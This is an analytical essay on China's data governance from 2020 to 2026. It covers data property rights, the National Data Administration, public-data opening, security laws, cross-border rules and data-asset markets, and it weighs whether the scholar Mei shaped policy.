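In April 2020 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on how markets should allocate the factors of production, and counted data as the fifth. They left the form of property rights in data for further study. Other concerns then came first, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People’s Republic of Data* (2026), a staff paper for a body that advises the US Congress. Regulators were curbing the big technology companies, and officials worried about leaks and foreign access. The paper dates the first significant opening for commercial use to 2022. (Its authors see data as a contest between the two countries, which probably affects their account of China's motives more than their figures.)

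The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's planning ministry, had a draft of the property rules by March 2022. *Some Views on Basic Systems for Data*, by one of the NDRC's departments, recommended separating the right to hold data from the right to use it. The Data Twenty Articles of December 2022 added the right to operate data products, and the 2026 registration guidelines use all three rights. In the earlier example of the factory's electricity readings, the power company might hold the readings, an analytics firm might process them, and a credit agency might sell a score based on the result, without any of the three needing to own the readings.

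The Review Commission's staff compare the three data rights with land leases in Chinese cities, where the state owns the land. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike urban land, the data has no undisputed owner.

The Articles treat three kinds of data differently:

- A firm may hold, use and earn from **enterprise data** that it lawfully collects, if the data involves no personal information or public interest. The stated reason is that the firm should get a reasonable return on its work.
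- Firms may use **personal data** only as far as the person has authorized. The Articles forbid forced consent and "blanket authorization", and suggest that trustees could supervise firms on behalf of individuals.
- **Public data** may be free, on conditions, for public governance and welfare. For commercial development the state may charge, at prices it guides.

People and firms that generate data also have a right to obtain, copy and transfer it. The smartwatch wearer could therefore take the heart-rate record to another platform, though the first platform might keep its copy.

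This gives Mei only part of what he wants, because dividing up control of data does not make it an asset in law. The Ministry of Finance came closer with provisional accounting rules that took effect in January 2024. A firm can now record data as an intangible asset if it plans to use or license it, or as inventory if it plans to sell it. These rules answer much of the first of Mei's ten questions, which was whether and how data could be listed as an asset. He still said in April 2025 that none of the ten had an answer. Perhaps he was waiting for a statute, since an accounting rule governs how a firm records its data but does not affect other people's claims to it.

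### Management

China set up the National Data Administration in 2023. According to the World Economic Forum's *National Data Administration*, its duties include coordinating data infrastructure and the sharing and use of data, and carrying out the national big data strategy. Mei calls for management institutions without naming any, and this agency is the closest match in Chinese policy.

The data agency shares work on data policy with many other bodies. The finance ministry writes the accounting rules, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reviews exports of data. The data agency coordinated with 26 ministries to build datasets for industry. It issued the December 2024 guidelines on national data infrastructure jointly with the NDRC and the industry ministry. CSET, which translated the guidelines, remarks that they do not identify who will implement or enforce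 the plan.

Policy roughly follows Mei's three levels. The guidelines divide data infrastructure into regional, industry and enterprise parts, which the state coordinates. The regional part fills a gap in Mei's framework, which has no separate level for provinces and cities even though they manage much of the country's public data. For industries, the National Data Administration's *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"* (2024 to 2026) aims to remove barriers to the flow of data in fields such as manufacturing, farming, finance and healthcare, and to use the data to train AI models for each field.

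### Sharing and opening

Under the infrastructure guidelines, regions and industries test competing technical approaches until 2026. In 2027 and 2028, the state builds the version meant for large-scale use and extends it to most large and medium-sized cities. The main structure should be in place by 2029. The plan includes a single national catalogue covering government, industries and enterprises, which would let users find data held in different places.

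Trusted data spaces are one of the approaches being tested. The state wants more than 100 by 2028, a target Mei cited with approval in his 2025 keynote. SESEC reports that in August 2025 the national committee on data standards asked for public comment on six technical documents, three for data infrastructure and three for trusted data spaces. Mei counts standards for data spaces among the proper tools of management, but his complaint that people treat data spaces as a technical job could also apply to a programme that advances through technical documents.

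The guidelines also list the DSSN. Mei would build it before the data spaces, whereas the guidelines treat the two as alternatives, along with blockchain networks and several other systems. Places may build a DSSN if it suits local conditions. The official approach makes sense for a trial period, since nobody yet knows which system data holders will join. Cities could end up with systems that do not connect, so the guidelines require common identifiers and interfaces for all of them.

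Mei complains that opening public data has made very little progress, though the number of published datasets suggests more. Local and provincial governments had published 478,205 open datasets on 257 platforms as of 2025, according to a Fudan University count cited by the Review Commission. The US government's data.gov had 363,521 in August 2026. Mei's complaint could still hold for users who need complete records, because 85% of the data on China's open platforms was incomplete in 2023, and some platforms require a China-based account. Local governments also grant some firms exclusive rights to develop products from public data, which is close to the licensed route that Mei fears is crowding out other routes.

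### Security and privacy

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed the two main laws in 2021. The Data Security Law requires the state to grade data by the harm that a leak or misuse could do to the country and the public, and it places extra duties on those who handle "important" or "core" data. The Personal Information Protection Law requires an organization to have a person's consent, or another legal ground, before it processes their information. For the diabetes study, the Data Security Law concerns the combined sensitivity of thousands of patient records, and the Personal Information Protection Law concerns what each patient agreed to.

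Both laws fit the precondition in Mei's definition of data governance, although he partly blames them for the reluctance to share.

The official remedy is largely technical. The Data Twenty Articles set out the principle that public data should be "available but not visible", meaning that the raw data stays with its provider and users receive a model, a verification or some other product. The infrastructure guidelines list ways of doing this, such as secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. For example, a bank could learn that a factory's electricity use fell by a third without seeing the meter readings.

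Firms cannot use these methods to determine whether their data counts as "important", and the Review Commission describes the guidance on that as ambiguous. Exchanges now offer some help. In 2023 the Shanghai Data Exchange published requirements for anyone transferring important data, including a security assessment and the regulator's consent, so companies at least have a procedure to follow.

### Cross-border flows

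Mei's only known remark on cross-border data comes from the April 2025 speech. Huanqiu reported him as saying that cross-border data flows were also becoming more restricted internationally, and that it would be hard to realize the value of data until someone solved this. He did not say whose restrictions he meant or how to loosen them.

In *论中国数据跨境制度的现状、问题与纾困路径*, Ye Chuanxing and Yan Wenguang describe China's three main routes for sending data abroad: a government security assessment, a standard contract or a certification. Some industries have additional rules. Ye and Yan argue that the parts of this system fit together badly, connect poorly with international rules and cost companies a good deal.

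The leadership has wanted easier data flows for some time, within limits. The Data Twenty Articles call for safe ways to move data for e-commerce, payments, supply chains and outsourcing. They also provide for national security reviews and for export controls on some data. In July 2024 the Central Committee asked for an efficient and convenient as well as secure mechanism (quoted in Zhu Min and Pan Liu, 2024, *数据产业高质量发展目标下的上海数据产业链构建*).

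By August 2026, according to the Review Commission, the internet regulator had eased the rules in three ways. It exempted whole categories, such as cross-border commerce. It simplified the security assessment, making reviews fewer and shorter. It also let free trade zones draw up "negative lists" of the important and personal data that needs an assessment before it is sent abroad. In principle, companies in the zone can send anything else without one. Foreign companies remain especially exposed, because they often need to send data to a head office abroad and China now treats a wider range of information as a security matter.

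If Mei was speaking about China, his remark is hard to reconcile with the easing; it fits better as a comment on the world. Zhang, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Governance of Cross-Border Flow of Industry-Specific Data*, find that countries which used to favour sovereignty, free flow or a balance of the two are converging on "controlled flow", with security as the precondition. They also criticize China's system for applying uniform rules to industries with different risks, treating too much as a security question and having weak coordination between departments. They propose finer supervision industry by industry, which would extend Mei's middle level to exports, as he has not done himself. Xu and Zuo (2025), in *China's Approach to Cross-Border Data Flow Governance*, are more favourable. They think China has found a distinctive balance between security and development that could help other countries.

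China is now promoting its approach abroad through the World Data Organization, which was founded in Beijing in early 2026 and already has over 200 members from 40 countries. Two earlier Chinese initiatives on global data rules had attracted little support by then.

### Did Mei influence the policy?

Setting his texts beside the policies shows how often the policy came first.

| Date | Policy | Mei |
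|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | The Politburo studies big data strategy | Briefs the session |
| 2019 | The Central Committee names data as a factor of production | Lectures to the national legislature on big data |
| 2020 | Opinions on factor markets | Book on data governance |
| 2021 | The two data laws | |
| 2022 | NDRC views (March); Data Twenty Articles (December) | Essay on the digital economy (by May) |
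| 2023 | National Data Administration; accounting rules | Ten questions |
| 2024 | Infrastructure guidelines (December) | Five obstacles (August) |
| 2025 | Draft standards for data spaces (August) | Three stages (April); keynote on data spaces (August) |

Mei's best-documented access to the leadership came before 2020. CCAS India's *Xi Jinping Outlines Big Data Strategy at Politburo Meeting* reports that he explained the subject to the Politburo on 8 December 2017 and offered suggestions. At that meeting, Xi Jinping called for a nationwide data-sharing platform, a market-driven approach and better protection of important data and privacy. Xinhua (2017) also reported Xi's call to integrate and share digital resources while keeping data secure. It is unclear whether Mei's advice influenced the speech, because CCAS India does not record what he suggested and the State Council had already ordered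 departments to share data in 2015.

The standards and research-planning posts listed in his University of Macau profile gave him other ways to reach officials, but they also date from before 2020. He lectured in 2019 to the same Standing Committee that passed the two data laws in 2021. He seems unlikely to have been behind those laws, however, since he has complained about their effect on data sharing.

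In some places Mei seems to be following the policy. The infrastructure guidelines define a trusted data space as a facility based on consensus rules that connects many parties to share and use data, an ecosystem for creating value together, and a vehicle for the national data market. Mei makes the same points in the same order in the Economic Daily digest eight months later, so he was probably repeating the official definition. His definition of data governance also has a precedent in the Data Twenty Articles, which make security and privacy preconditions and call for joint participation and shared dividends.

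The guidelines listed the DSSN eight months before Mei proposed it in his Guiyang keynote. But the Chinese term that CSET translates as "data switching service network" is 数联网, the name of the Internet of Data project led by Peking University's computer science school. The idea may therefore have entered national policy from Mei's own university, although the guidelines don't credit anyone with it.

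There is little sign that Mei influenced policy on data property rights. The NDRC's 2022 views name no individual adviser. Mei still listed property rights among his ten questions in 2023, after the Data Twenty Articles had set out the official position. No source found for the period since 2020 credits him with shaping a particular policy.

### Results and criticism

Official results are strongest for AI. Huang, Fan and Song (2026), in *Data as Intellectual Property*, cite a national survey that counted more than 110,000 high-quality datasets in 2025, up 61.1% in a year. AI training and inference used 199.48 exabytes of data, up 42.9% and equivalent to about 0.4% of the 52.26 zettabytes China generated in 2025. Volume is a poor guide to usefulness, but the gap somewhat supports Mei's view that AI is only one use of data among many.

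Policy has been moving the other way. The National Data Administration promotes an "AI-Ready" standard, which grades datasets partly on whether they measurably improve a model's performance. This answers Mei's question about how to measure the value of data, but only for data used to improve models.

The market for everything else is harder to judge. In *数据要素发展报告* (2025), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology concluded that the development of data as a factor of production had entered a stage of systematic construction and large-scale application. According to the Review Commission's figures, the share of data transactions made on or registered with official exchanges rose from under 5% in 2021 to around 20% in 2024. Yet the largest exchanges each trade only a few billion yuan a year, in a market worth over 200 billion. Most trades are still private deals. According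 to the paper, the exchange figures conflict and sometimes mix annual totals with cumulative ones, so the 20% deserves little weight.

Large technology companies have largely stayed away from the exchanges. This fits Mei's impression that data holders are reluctant, but the Commission's staff give different reasons. They say firms regard their data as a competitive advantage and doubt the reliability of exchanges run by a state that cracked down on them a few years ago, neither of which clearer privacy law would change.

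**Fragmented markets.** Local exchanges often list duplicate or poor-quality data. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Framework and Pathway for the Construction of a Unified Data-Element Market*, find problems in the market's institutions, infrastructure, services and standards. They recommend securing a supply of good data and safe storage first, then working on efficient trading. The Data Twenty Articles had already ordered strict control over the number of trading venues, and 24 exchanges agreed in May 2024 to align their naming, procedures and security. At the end of 2025 Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration, counted at least 4,000 connected exchanges, infrastructure operators and data merchants with more than 13,000 products and services, or roughly three each. His *Advancing the Digital China Initiative via High-Level Data Infrastructure* (2026) presents national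 infrastructure as an effective way to overcome the market's difficulties. It could well help buyers find data and reduce duplication, but it will do less for a company that distrusts the exchange.

When rights to data are unclear, the gains go at first to whoever collects or processes it, and the people whose activity produced it may get nothing. Collectors also worry that a later law could disrupt their business. Zhu and Pan, who think the policy has achieved a good deal, also list ownership and the division of returns among its unsolved problems. The official response is the trial registration system of July 2026. A registration certificate should reassure a data collector such as a fitness platform, but it does not get smartwatch wearers paid for the data they produce.

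The accounting rules base the value of data on what it cost to produce, which may be far from what it will earn. By December 2025, 136 listed companies had recorded 3.8 billion yuan of data as assets, about 28 million each on average. By March 2026, 417 unlisted companies had also done so. More than 300 of these were local state-owned firms, which had reason to want more assets to set against their debts.

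Borrowing against data grew faster. Companies sold 5 billion yuan of securities backed by data assets in 2025, and the cumulative total reached 20 billion by May 2026. Most were to be repaid from sources other than the data. The first issue to rely on data alone, for 532 million yuan, came that May with a guarantee from a state-owned financial company. In June the government stopped approving new issues. Underwriting standards were doubtful, and many issuers were companies through which local governments borrow, using data to get round limits on their debt. These issuers had skipped the valuation that Mei's capital stage requires, and investors relied mostly on the guarantees.
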